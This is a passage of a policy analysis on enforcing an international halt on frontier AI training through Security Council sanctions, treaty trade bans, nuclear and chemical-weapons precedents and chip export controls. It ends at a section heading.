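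The objection is stronger for AI, because fifteen governments, two of which host nearly all the leading developers, would set the terms on which the other 178 could use a technology central to their economies. According to RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), the Russian mission to the UN warned in September that Western states, which predominate in the Council, were likely to use it to impose an approach that protects their lead in AI. The sponsors of an AI resolution could answer some of this criticism by holding open debates first and giving the ban an end date, but the excluded states would still have no vote.

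### What an AI resolution would have to contain

Diplomats could assemble most of the text from existing resolutions.

| Part | What an AI resolution might provide | Existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Unmonitored training above a set number of FLOP threatens the peace | Resolution 1540 |
| Prohibited conduct | States must forbid such runs on their territory and any help for runs elsewhere | Resolutions 1373 and 1540 |
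| Listed goods | Advanced AI chips, their memory, and the machines that make them | Resolution 1718 on North Korea (2006) |
| Sanctions committee | All fifteen Council members name violators and grant exemptions, by consensus | North Korea committee |
| Expert panel | Specialists in chips and training investigate violations and report | North Korea panel, 2009–2024 |
| Exemptions | Existing models, approved medical research and humanitarian work | Resolution 2664 on humanitarian aid (2022) |
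| Review date | The measures lapse after a fixed term unless the Council renews them | Twelve-month arms embargo on Eritrea and Ethiopia (2000) |

The goods are the easiest part to define, because governments that control chip exports already have technical definitions. But the list would need frequent updating, and a committee that works by consensus might not manage it, because one member could block the addition of a new chip to protect its own manufacturer.

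Investigations would need more than an ordinary expert panel. Panels mostly work from documents, interviews and visits the host agrees to, and none of these would reveal much about the work inside a declared data centre. The Council can order a country to admit inspectors, as it did with Iraq in 1991, but Iraq had just lost the Gulf War and had no veto. For frontier AI, the Council would probably have to rely on a separate inspectorate like the one in the MIRI draft.

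Who can end the halt depends on whether the sanctions have an end date. If they have none, lifting them takes a new resolution, and any permanent member can keep them in place by vetoing it. The sanctions on Iraq had no end date and lasted from 1990 until the American invasion in 2003, long after some permanent members wanted to relax them. If the sanctions expire on a set date, any permanent member can end them by vetoing the renewal, so an American president who disliked the halt would only have to wait for that date. Governments that fear the halt will end too early would prefer no end date, while those that fear a permanent ban would prefer a set one, so negotiators would be unlikely to settle this point on technical grounds.

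### Snapback and the dispute over Iran

Snapback was an attempt to get around this problem. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with six powers, and the Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231 and agreed to lift its earlier sanctions. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another. The old sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within thirty days to keep them lifted. Because Britain, France and the United States could each veto that resolution, Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran.

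The United States tried to use the clause in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the fifteen Council members replied that the United States was no longer a participant because it had left, and the Council took no action on its notification.

Britain, France and Germany tried again to restore the sanctions on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes, with nine against and two abstentions. A week later a Chinese and Russian proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin. In the view of the states that wanted them, the sanctions returned at the end of the month. Iran, China and Russia said the notification was invalid because the three Europeans had broken their own commitments under the deal and skipped its dispute procedure. In October they declared that resolution 2231 had expired. China and Russia, both permanent members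 of the Council, therefore hold that the restored sanctions have no legal force.

An AI resolution could use snapback as part of its release condition. If the Council eased the training limit after experts judged new safety methods reliable, and a model trained under the looser limit then behaved dangerously, one government could restore the old limit without winning a vote. The mechanism could even bind a permanent member. If China notified the Council of an American violation, it could veto the resolution that would keep the limit lifted, and the United States could not use its own veto to stop the limit from returning. But both countries would have to agree to this in advance. Accepting such a clause for themselves would be a much larger concession than accepting one for Iran, as Russia and China did in 2015.

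Given the Iranian dispute, the text should specify which states can give notice and whether a state loses that right by breaking its own promises or leaving the agreement. It could also require a technical finding from an inspectorate before the thirty-day period starts, which would make it harder for a government to use snapback against a commercial rival. Thirty days is too long, because on the MIRI paper's faster assumptions, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could complete two runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time.

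### How the North Korea panel ended

From 2009, a panel of up to seven experts, raised to eight in 2013, investigated violations of the UN sanctions on North Korea. It reported on ship-to-ship oil transfers, cyber theft and, in its last years, suspected arms shipments to Russia. The Council renewed the panel's mandate every year until 2024. On 28 March that year, Russia, which had asked for an end date on the sanctions themselves, vetoed the renewal. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The panel closed on 30 April.

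The sanctions remained in force and the committee that oversees them still existed, but the Council had lost its investigators. In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The team can publish what its members' intelligence services are willing to release. But it has no UN mandate, and its members are the United States and ten of its partners, so governments can easily dismiss its findings.

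This arrangement was weak because the sanctions were permanent but the panel's mandate lasted only a year. For an AI resolution, the simplest remedy would be to give the investigators the same term as the ban. A stronger remedy would be to place them in an organisation with its own treaty and budget, as nuclear inspectors are at the International Atomic Energy Agency, so that a Security Council veto could not end their work.

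### The rights of people on the list

The Council's sanctions committees can name people and companies whose assets every state must freeze. In October 2001 the committee for Al-Qaida and the Taliban listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. He got no hearing and saw no evidence, and the European Union froze his assets because of the listing.

In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him. The court reviewed the EU regulation that carried out the Security Council's resolution, without claiming any power to review the resolution itself. It found that the EU had violated his rights to be heard, to effective review by a court and to property. The EU then sent him a summary of the reasons and kept the freeze. In 2013 the court ruled for him again, holding that the authorities must be able to support at least one of their reasons with evidence. By then the UN committee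 had taken him off its list, eleven years after putting him on.

Partly because of such cases, in 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who examines requests for removal. Since 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the name comes off after sixty days unless the whole committee agrees to keep it or a member refers the case to the Council. Under the usual rule, a single member can keep a name on the list. The Ombudsperson process applies only to the list for Islamic State and Al-Qaida. People on the other lists apply through an office called the focal point, and the committee still decides.

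An AI sanctions committee would have the same trouble with evidence. Suppose it listed a Malaysian chip broker for supplying a secret data centre, based on an intercepted message. A European court could annul the asset freeze if the government that intercepted the message refused to share it, but sharing it might reveal to the broker's customers how they had been caught. The European court accepts that judges may have to examine some material in private, but they still need access to it. Giving an ombudsperson access to such material from the start would lower the risk of a successful challenge. A general ban on supplying chips would avoid most of these problems because it wouldn't involve accusing anyone by name.

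### What the Council has done on AI

Britain chaired the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. China warned that the technology must not become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it for censorship, as ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports. Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, chaired another meeting in 2024.

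By the next debate, in September 2025, the United States had changed its position. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that the United States rejected all efforts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, noted the contrast with the US position less than a year earlier. The change is a reason not to treat any of these positions as permanent.

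On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece promised in a joint statement to keep considering what AI means for the Council's work. France was the only permanent member to sign. The four countries took no position on how to govern AI, which the Stimson Center attributes to disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing it.

The Council returned to the subject several times in 2026. On 2 September it held an informal dialogue on using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts. Later that month its members were due to adopt a statement on terrorism, after reportedly tense talks, partly over new language on technology (Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026)). France then convened the meeting of 23 September at which Altman and Amodei spoke. Global Issues also reports that a new informal group of experts on technology, peace and security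 first met on 18 November. On 24 November Latvia chaired a debate on technology and conflict resolution.

None of this produced a resolution on AI. The NYU Center on International Cooperation mentions only debates and statements in its account of the Council's record, and reports of the later meetings mention no resolution either. The closest text is a resolution on the use of digital technologies to harm children in armed conflict, which Greece drafted and the Council adopted unanimously (UA.News, *UN Security Council adopts resolution on digital threats to children*). It calls on states to comply better with their existing duties and does not address training AI models.

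### Where the five permanent members stand

France is the most favourable of the five. At the September meeting, its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI capabilities should develop no faster than people's ability to understand and control them, and urged states to write common rules within the UN, Xinhua reports. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). That promise suggests that Britain does not see the Council as the main place to act.

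The United States is the clearest opponent. Kratsios told the same meeting that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause. He wanted the Council to help governments share good practice and build their own expertise.

China's position is less clear. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, wants the UN to be the main channel for governing technology and says that AI must remain under human control. But in the November debate, Xinhua reports, he warned against stretching the idea of national security and building technological barriers. China criticizes American chip controls in similar terms, so it would probably object to the list of banned goods even if it could accept a limit on training.

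Russia wants each state to choose its own controls and wants any international dialogue to work by consensus. It has argued for years that the Council's work on AI duplicates what other UN bodies do.

As reported, none of the five asked the Council for a binding order. The NYU paper concludes that the permanent members do not agree enough even to create a new subsidiary body or agenda item on AI. A sanctions committee would be a subsidiary body. The paper recommends smaller steps, including regular briefings and a clearer account of how AI relates to Article 39.

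An order would be more realistic if the United States and China first reached a deal. They could then ask the Council to apply the deal's limits to all states, including those that had stayed outside a treaty like MIRI's. The Council endorsed the Iran nuclear deal in a similar way, after the parties had agreed on it.

Russia would still have a veto, and it might demand major concessions for not using it. Its recent conduct on military AI is not encouraging. In October, Russia and the United States were among the five states that voted against a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, while 163 states supported it. When the parties to the Convention on Conventional Weapons met in Geneva the next month to decide whether to open such negotiations, Russia objected to letting observers take part and kept the parties from adopting an agenda on the first day (The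 Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*).

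## A treaty that penalises breach and shuts out non-parties

States that cannot get an order from the Security Council can write penalties into a treaty. The members agree in advance what they will withhold from a member that breaks the treaty and from a country that stays out, and no state has a veto unless the treaty grants one. Scher and colleagues think a halt needs some leverage over non-members, because even if the United States and China stopped together, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

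### Trade bans in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Under the current text of *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme, members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-parties starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. Members also agreed not to give new subsidies, credit or insurance for exporting CFC-making equipment to non-parties.

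These bans apply without proof of a violation. Customs officers can check whether a country is on the list of parties and act without a finding by any committee. A non-party that meets the protocol's limits and supplies data proving this can keep trading if a meeting of the parties agrees. A party that rejects a later amendment counts as a non-party for the chemicals that amendment covers.

The Montreal Protocol's trade bans seem to have worked mostly as a threat. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and electronics, joined in 1992, and by 2009 every UN member had ratified. The bans were not the only reason, since chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and from 1990 a fund paid developing countries' costs.

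Taiwan is the most instructive case for AI. It could not join the Montreal Protocol because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it cut its use of CFCs as the protocol required, to protect its trade. An AI treaty would face the same problem, and could hardly leave out Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC is based. The drafters could copy the protocol's exemption for non-parties that comply, or let Taiwan join as a "separate customs territory", as it did when it entered the World Trade Organization in 2002. Either option would need China's agreement.

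Members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible, since the finished board shows no trace of the solvent. A ban on software written by an illegally trained model would have the same problem.

Members that miss their own targets go through a separate non-compliance procedure, which another member, the secretariat or the country itself can start. A committee of ten parties reviews the case and makes recommendations, and the full meeting of the parties decides. It can respond with technical or financial help, a formal caution, or suspension of rights under the protocol, including rights to trade. Under UNEP's *Article 4A*, a member that still produces a chemical for its home market after the phase-out date automatically loses the right to export used or recycled stocks of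 it, except for destruction.

In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The parties offered help and restricted its exports to other former Soviet states. Russia objected to the restrictions but stayed in the protocol, and it closed its plants in 2000 after foreign donors paid towards the cost. Russia was relatively easy to deal with because it had admitted the problem and wanted the money. A country secretly training a model for military advantage would probably not report itself or stop for a subsidy.

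Chips also differ from CFCs in ways that weaken a trade ban. A data centre can run for years on the chips it has, whereas an old refrigerator leaks and needs refilling. Scientists can also detect CFC emissions by measuring the air, which they can't do for a training run. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Finally, the protocol's founders included the main CFC producers, so outsiders needed them. An AI treaty would not have that leverage over the United States.

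### Chemical weapons and the case of Syria

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, may transfer the most dangerous listed chemicals, such as sarin, only to each other and only for purposes like medical research. Since 2000 they have also had to limit trade in some less dangerous ingredients to other members. They can sell chemicals with large civilian markets to non-members if the buyer's government certifies the use.

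These rules are in an annex. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains that the annex has the same legal force as the articles. Members can make technical changes to an annex without ratifying them. If the Executive Council recommends a change and no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved. An AI treaty could use this method to keep its list of chips up to date, although a single objection forces a slower procedure.

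The lists themselves are harder to copy, because a hospital and a training cluster can use the same H100. Sarin is dangerous in any quantity, but the danger from H100s comes from thousands of them working together. A chip treaty would therefore have to count the chips each buyer already owns and check whether several small buyers are really one large one.

Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention provides three responses to members that break the rules. If a state ignores the Executive Council's request to fix a problem by a set date, the Conference, where all members sit, can suspend that state's rights until it complies. If a violation seriously damages the convention's purpose, the Conference can recommend collective measures, such as trade restrictions. It must bring especially grave cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

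No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has a veto. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that the Executive Council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of its members, and that the Conference votes, also by two-thirds, if it can't reach consensus. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. The MIRI draft borrows its disputes procedure from the convention, according to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, and shortens the time to answer a complaint from ten days to five. But it replaces the convention's voting rules with consensus between the United States and China.

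Syria has been the test of Article XII. It joined the convention in 2013, during its civil war, and its forces went on using chemical weapons. UN investigators lost their mandate in November 2017 after a Russian veto. The following June, the convention's members voted 82 to 24 to create an investigation team within the convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), where Russia voted against the plan but had no veto.

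In April 2020 the new team concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in March 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and factories. Trapp and Tang (2021), in *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance*, report that Syria declared nothing. In April 2021, four years after the attacks, the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office, by 87 votes to 15 according to DW. This was the first suspension in the OPCW's history.

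Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the penalty "largely symbolic". In November 2023 the Conference went further and recommended that members stop supplying Syria with certain chemicals and equipment. That is closer to what an AI treaty would need, but governments are free to ignore a recommendation.

The suspension did have a definite release condition, which was a report from the OPCW's director-general that Syria had completed every step demanded of it. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) allowed the Executive Council to restore Syria's rights after "taking into account any progress made", without setting a precedent. The Council restored them by consensus in July 2026. Taha's *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026)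 reports that the new government had by then amended its declaration and taken initial steps towards destroying what remained.

This was a sensible way to treat a cooperative new government, but it shows how easily members can replace a technical condition for lifting restrictions with a political judgement. If members of an AI treaty lifted restrictions on a developer's country after a friendlier government took office, the dangerous model might still be on the same servers.

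### Nuclear safeguards and referral to the Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. If its inspectors find that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, the case goes to a Board of 35 governments, which can usually decide by simple majority. The Board can cut off the agency's assistance to that country. The IAEA's statute also requires the Board to report non-compliance to the UN Security Council, which decides whether to impose further sanctions.

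The UN Security Council has responded differently to each report from the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1993 North Korea refused inspectors access to two sites after samples suggested that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. The Board referred the case within weeks, and the Council urged North Korea to cooperate. The Council imposed compulsory sanctions only in 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test. The Board reported Iran in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions ten months later. The Board reported Syria in 2011 over a suspected secret reactor, but the Council took no action.

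The Security Council would be the weak point in enforcing an AI treaty, because the United States and China could veto action against themselves. None of the countries that the IAEA Board has reported to the Council had a veto. The five permanent members also accept nuclear inspections only voluntarily and exclude their military programmes from them, so the safeguards system offers no precedent for compulsory inspection of the strongest powers.

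Nuclear inspectors also have an easier time measuring what they monitor. They try to detect the loss of a set quantity of material, 8 kilograms for plutonium, before anyone could turn it into a bomb. No comparable figure exists for a dangerous AI model, and someone can take a copy of its weights while the original stays in place.

Nuclear exporters have also relaxed their rules for an outsider that was an attractive customer. India has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and after it tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters formed a group to tighten their controls. In 2008, at Washington's urging, the group exempted India. A large country outside an AI treaty might reasonably expect chip exporters to make a similar exception.

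### What the law of treaties allows

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out the rules for making, breaking and leaving treaties. The United States has not ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to them. Members of an AI treaty therefore could not declare a training run in a non-party illegal, or send inspectors there without that state's permission.

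A treaty can ban trade with non-parties without binding them, because the ban's duties fall only on members. If the Netherlands joins a treaty and promises not to sell lithography machines to outsiders, only the Netherlands takes on a new obligation. The outsider loses a supplier, but it had no general right to buy from that supplier. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state need not continue trading with another unless it has specifically committed to do so. Some trade agreements contain such commitments.

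Pressure on outsiders increases as membership grows, because each new member leaves them with one fewer supplier and customer. When only a few countries have joined, an outsider can buy elsewhere and may even profit from the members' restraint. Once every important supplier has joined, staying out is expensive. *Non-party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements* applies the same reasoning to the plastics treaty and advises its negotiators to consider banning imports from non-parties altogether.

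Under Article 60, a breach is "material" if a state repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The other parties can then unanimously suspend or end the treaty, either for the offender alone or for everyone. A party especially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. If the breach radically changes the position of every party, as secret rearmament would under a disarmament treaty, any of the others can suspend its own obligations.

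That remedy suits an AI halt badly. If China broke the training limit, Article 60 might free the United States to start training again, which would add a second dangerous run to the first. But Article 60 also leaves room for any penalties written into the treaty. A good treaty would therefore require members to stop supplying the offender after a breach while keeping their own limits in force. It is doubtful that they would comply as a rival pulled ahead.

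Under Article 54, a state can withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties agree. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 lets a state leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then with at least twelve months' notice. Leaving out the clause to lock everyone in would make governments more reluctant to sign. A ban on trade with non-parties is probably a better deterrent, since a country that withdraws becomes a non-party and loses its supplies.

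### An outsider with 20,000 chips

Suppose a country outside the treaty has a data centre with 20,000 H100s, and every major supplier of chips and cloud computing is a member. At 40 per cent of their top speed, these chips together perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 35 hours and reach 10²⁶ in under five months.

The members first stop selling chips to the sanctioned state. It can't add to its H100s or replace them with a newer generation, but its existing data centres work as well as before, and a training run already under way would finish.

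Next they withdraw spare parts, repairs and software updates, which does more damage, but slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips and their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. If every interruption had meant a dead chip, about 9 per cent of the chips would fail in a year. This is an overestimate, because many faults clear after a restart. Even at that rate, the country would have about 15,000 working chips after three years, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take a little over six months. Failures in cooling or networking equipment could stop the data centre sooner.

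Finally, the members' cloud companies close the country's accounts. Its developers can no longer rent chips abroad or use the members' best models to write code and generate training data. For a country with one data centre, this could be the most immediate loss, because its ordinary businesses would need the same 20,000 chips that the developers want for training. Members could also refuse to buy AI services from the country, which would reduce the income that pays for the electricity.

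The non-party could still download and improve existing open models, trade with other non-parties, develop better algorithms, and try to make its own chips, though these would probably be much worse. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, after three years the remaining 15,000 chips could do about twenty times as much as the original 20,000 could at the start, though a halt would presumably slow that progress. Denying supplies alone would therefore not stop the country from training. It would mainly slow the country's growth and give it a reason to negotiate.

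An exemption like the ozone treaty's would give a non-party something to negotiate for. If it accepted the training limit and let inspectors verify this, the members could restore its supplies in the reverse of the order in which they cut them off. Cloud access would come first because the members can cut it off again within minutes, and chips would come last because they are hard to take back.

### One treaty or several

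Negotiators could put everything into one treaty, as they did for chemical weapons. Or they could start with a framework convention that sets general aims and creates a regular meeting of the parties, then add binding limits in later protocols. Governments protected the ozone layer this way, with a convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals of both kinds for AI.

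| Agreement | Type | Opened or adopted | In force | US Senate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | Framework | 1985 | 1988 | Approved 1986 |
| Montreal Protocol | Protocol | 1987 | 1989 | Approved unanimously, 1988 |
| UN climate convention | Framework | 1992 | 1994 | Approved 1992 |
| Kyoto Protocol | Protocol | 1997 | 2005 | Never submitted |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Complete treaty | 1993 | 1997 | Approved 74 to 26, 1997 |

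The chemical weapons dates leave out more than a decade of earlier negotiation. A framework is quicker to agree because it commits states to little, but it restrains nobody until a protocol follows, which can take a long time, as the climate talks show. Even the ozone treaties took over four years from the first signatures to the first binding limits. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate of threefold a year, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP to train at the start of such a process would need little more than 10²⁴ by the end.

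Each protocol also needs its own ratification. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, so a framework followed by three protocols could require four Senate votes. A president can avoid the Senate with an executive agreement, but the next president can usually abandon it just as easily, as Donald Trump did with the Iran deal in 2018.

The Montreal Protocol reduced this burden. Its parties can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, provided that majority includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The change binds every party, including those that voted against it, without new ratification. Only adding new chemicals requires an amendment. The same rule would let the parties to an AI treaty lower its FLOP threshold every year without another Senate vote, though that might make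 senators less willing to approve the treaty.

The treaty would also need a rule for when it enters into force. The Montreal Protocol needed eleven ratifications from states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the substances it controlled. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states, several of which have refused, and is still not in force. Requiring ratification by both the United States and China would reassure each that it would not be bound alone, but would also let either one keep the treaty from ever taking effect. A threshold based on shares of chip production would avoid naming states, but would need a way to count Taiwan's share.

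For an interlock, a short treaty that limits training, bans supplying outsiders and allows the limit to be adjusted seems better than a framework alone. The trade ban needs an agreed limit, because without one an outsider has nothing definite to comply with. Later protocols could add rules on research and detailed inspection methods, which are harder to negotiate. Scher and colleagues also propose building up to their full agreement in stages.

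## Export controls on chips and chipmaking machines

A treaty's ban on supplying outsiders would work through its members' export laws. Several governments already use such laws to restrict exports of AI hardware, mainly to China. These controls are effective because a few companies in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea make chips and chipmaking machines that nobody else can yet match.

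### The supply chain

Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train frontier models but owns no chip factory. It sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints them in layers onto silicon. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells machines that use it. These machines contain mirrors from Germany and light sources from San Diego.

Older "immersion" machines from ASML and Nikon can also print fairly advanced chips if the factory exposes the same layer several times, but this is slower and ruins more chips. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC uses this method to produce processors for Huawei.

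An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it.

| Stage | Main companies | Home government |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD | United States |
| Lithography machines | ASML; Nikon for older types | Netherlands; Japan |
| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA; Tokyo Electron | United States; Japan |
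| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |

Each government can forbid exports from its own territory. Taiwan, for example, put Huawei and SMIC on its list of restricted customers in June 2025. The United States also claims authority over much of what foreign makers of chips and chipmaking machines produce, because they use American technology.

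### How the American controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for US controls on civilian and dual-use goods. It lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence to export an item from the United States, to send it from one foreign country to another (a "reexport"), or to transfer it within a foreign country. BIS can change its rules without consulting the public first, and its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China took effect on the day of publication. The administration could therefore turn a treaty body's finding into an American export ban quickly if it wanted to.

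The Commerce Control List describes the controlled items and classifies AI chips mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for chips with high performance for their area.

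The Entity List names foreign companies and people. Suppliers need a licence to send most listed companies anything under US jurisdiction, even goods that other companies in the same country can buy without one. A committee of officials from several departments can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. One department's objection could therefore keep a company on the list even after it had met the conditions for removal.

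BIS also sets a licence policy for how officials should treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial" they normally refuse, while under "case-by-case review" they weigh each application. BIS can allow or block a trade by changing this policy, without changing the list of controlled chips.

The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to goods from foreign factories. All of its versions depend on how the item was made and where or to whom it is going. An item can qualify if its maker used certain American technology or software, or if a "major component" of the factory is itself a product of such technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) counts any equipment used in any stage of production, including testing, as a major component. One American testing machine could therefore bring a Taiwanese factory's chips under US law, and every leading chip factory has many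 American machines.

In 2020 BIS widened the rule to cover chips made for Huawei, then one of TSMC's largest customers, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

The rule's legal basis is open to dispute. *Out of Control*, an article in the Chicago Journal of International Law, argues that versions of the rule aimed at listed companies may exceed the 2018 Act. The Act requires unilateral controls to be narrowly targeted, and the article argues that courts should read it to fit international limits on a state's jurisdiction. It accepts, however, that the rule is hard to challenge in practice. Foreign chipmakers have a strong reason to comply anyway, since losing American tools and software would hurt them more than losing a customer.

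### One chip from California to China

Suppose Nvidia designs a B200, a Blackwell-generation chip, in California. TSMC makes it in Taiwan, another Taiwanese company builds it into a server, and a Malaysian reseller buys the server and finds a customer in China.

US law covers the design files, even in Taiwan, because they are American technology. The foreign direct product rule applies to the finished chip because it has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,000 and is made with American designs and machines.

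TSMC also has to check who designed the chip, in case a front company is ordering for a banned buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires factories to presume that certain advanced processors are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), factories in any country have needed a licence since November 2026 to transfer such a chip if BIS has neither approved nor authorised its designer.

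A controlled chip remains subject to US law when it is built into a server, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. According to the compliance-data firm Kharon, Applied Materials partly assembled chipmaking machines for SMIC in the United States and finished them in South Korea, believing this could make them foreign goods outside US control. BIS also rejected that reasoning.

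The sale to Malaysia now needs a licence too. Until November 2026, US rules required a licence for sales to about 40 countries and to companies headquartered in China or similar states, wherever those companies operated, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Malaysian companies were in neither group. The November rule added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, which has its own exemptions. In Malaysia, a buyer with American headquarters is exempt if BIS receives monthly reports.

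The resale to China is a reexport, so the Malaysian company needs an American licence for it too, and BIS would normally refuse it. Selling to the Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary would not get around the rule, because the rule depends on where the parent company has its headquarters.

If the reseller ships the server anyway, the United States can fine it, prosecute its managers if it can arrest them, or put the company on the Entity List. American rules also forbid anyone to finance, service or use an item that they know is involved in a violation. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) reports that BIS applied this prohibition to the Ascend chips that Huawei designs in China, because BIS considered them products of a violation. These penalties would not shut down a server in Shenzhen, and the United States would need help from the Chinese authorities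 to do that.

### The Dutch and Japanese controls

ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government let the company's licence to ship one expire. In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an unpublished understanding to restrict less advanced machines as well. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's better immersion machines in September.

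Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese rule on exporting chipmaking machines names China. The Dutch rule applies to exports to any destination outside the EU, while Japan has a simpler procedure for 42 favoured countries. Both governments could therefore refuse machines to another country without a new law, which would be useful for an interlock.

In October 2023 the United States then extended its own equipment controls to machines for making certain chips below 16 nanometres, apparently to match its allies' controls (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). American rules also covered some older ASML machines that the Dutch rule left out. A year later the Dutch government required its own export licences for those machines, so it kept the licensing decisions.

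The allies' controls still have gaps. Burnham (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, reports that ASML has serviced machines already in China and that Tokyo Electron has sold key inputs to Chinese firms. He wants the United States to press the Dutch and Japanese governments to close these gaps, and to raise the possibility of using the foreign direct product rule if they do not. Lithography machines need regular maintenance, so withdrawing service would probably cut Chinese production sooner than refusing to sell new machines.

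### Why Wassenaar has given way to smaller groups

Governments used to agree on which goods to control mainly through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996. Its 42 members include Russia but not China or Taiwan. They adopt lists of weapons and dual-use goods by consensus, and each member then decides under its own law which exports to allow. Members cannot block each other's sales. Under CoCom, the body Western countries used during the Cold War, any member could block another's sale of listed goods to the Soviet bloc.

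Any member of the Wassenaar Arrangement can block changes to its control lists, and Russia has blocked many updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan and several European countries therefore adopted similar controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment outside the arrangement. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) waived some licence requirements for countries with equivalent controls, which gave others a reason to follow. In 2025 the EU added items to its common control list that Wassenaar had failed to adopt.

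A small group suits chipmaking better, because the governments that matter are few and mostly allied. It can update its control list without Russia's agreement. But no treaty obliges its members to keep the national rules they have coordinated, so any of them can leave by changing its own law. China also has no part in the decisions. The group can deny it equipment, but gives it no assurance that the members' own developers are under any limit.

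### From the 2022 rules to the AI Diffusion Rule

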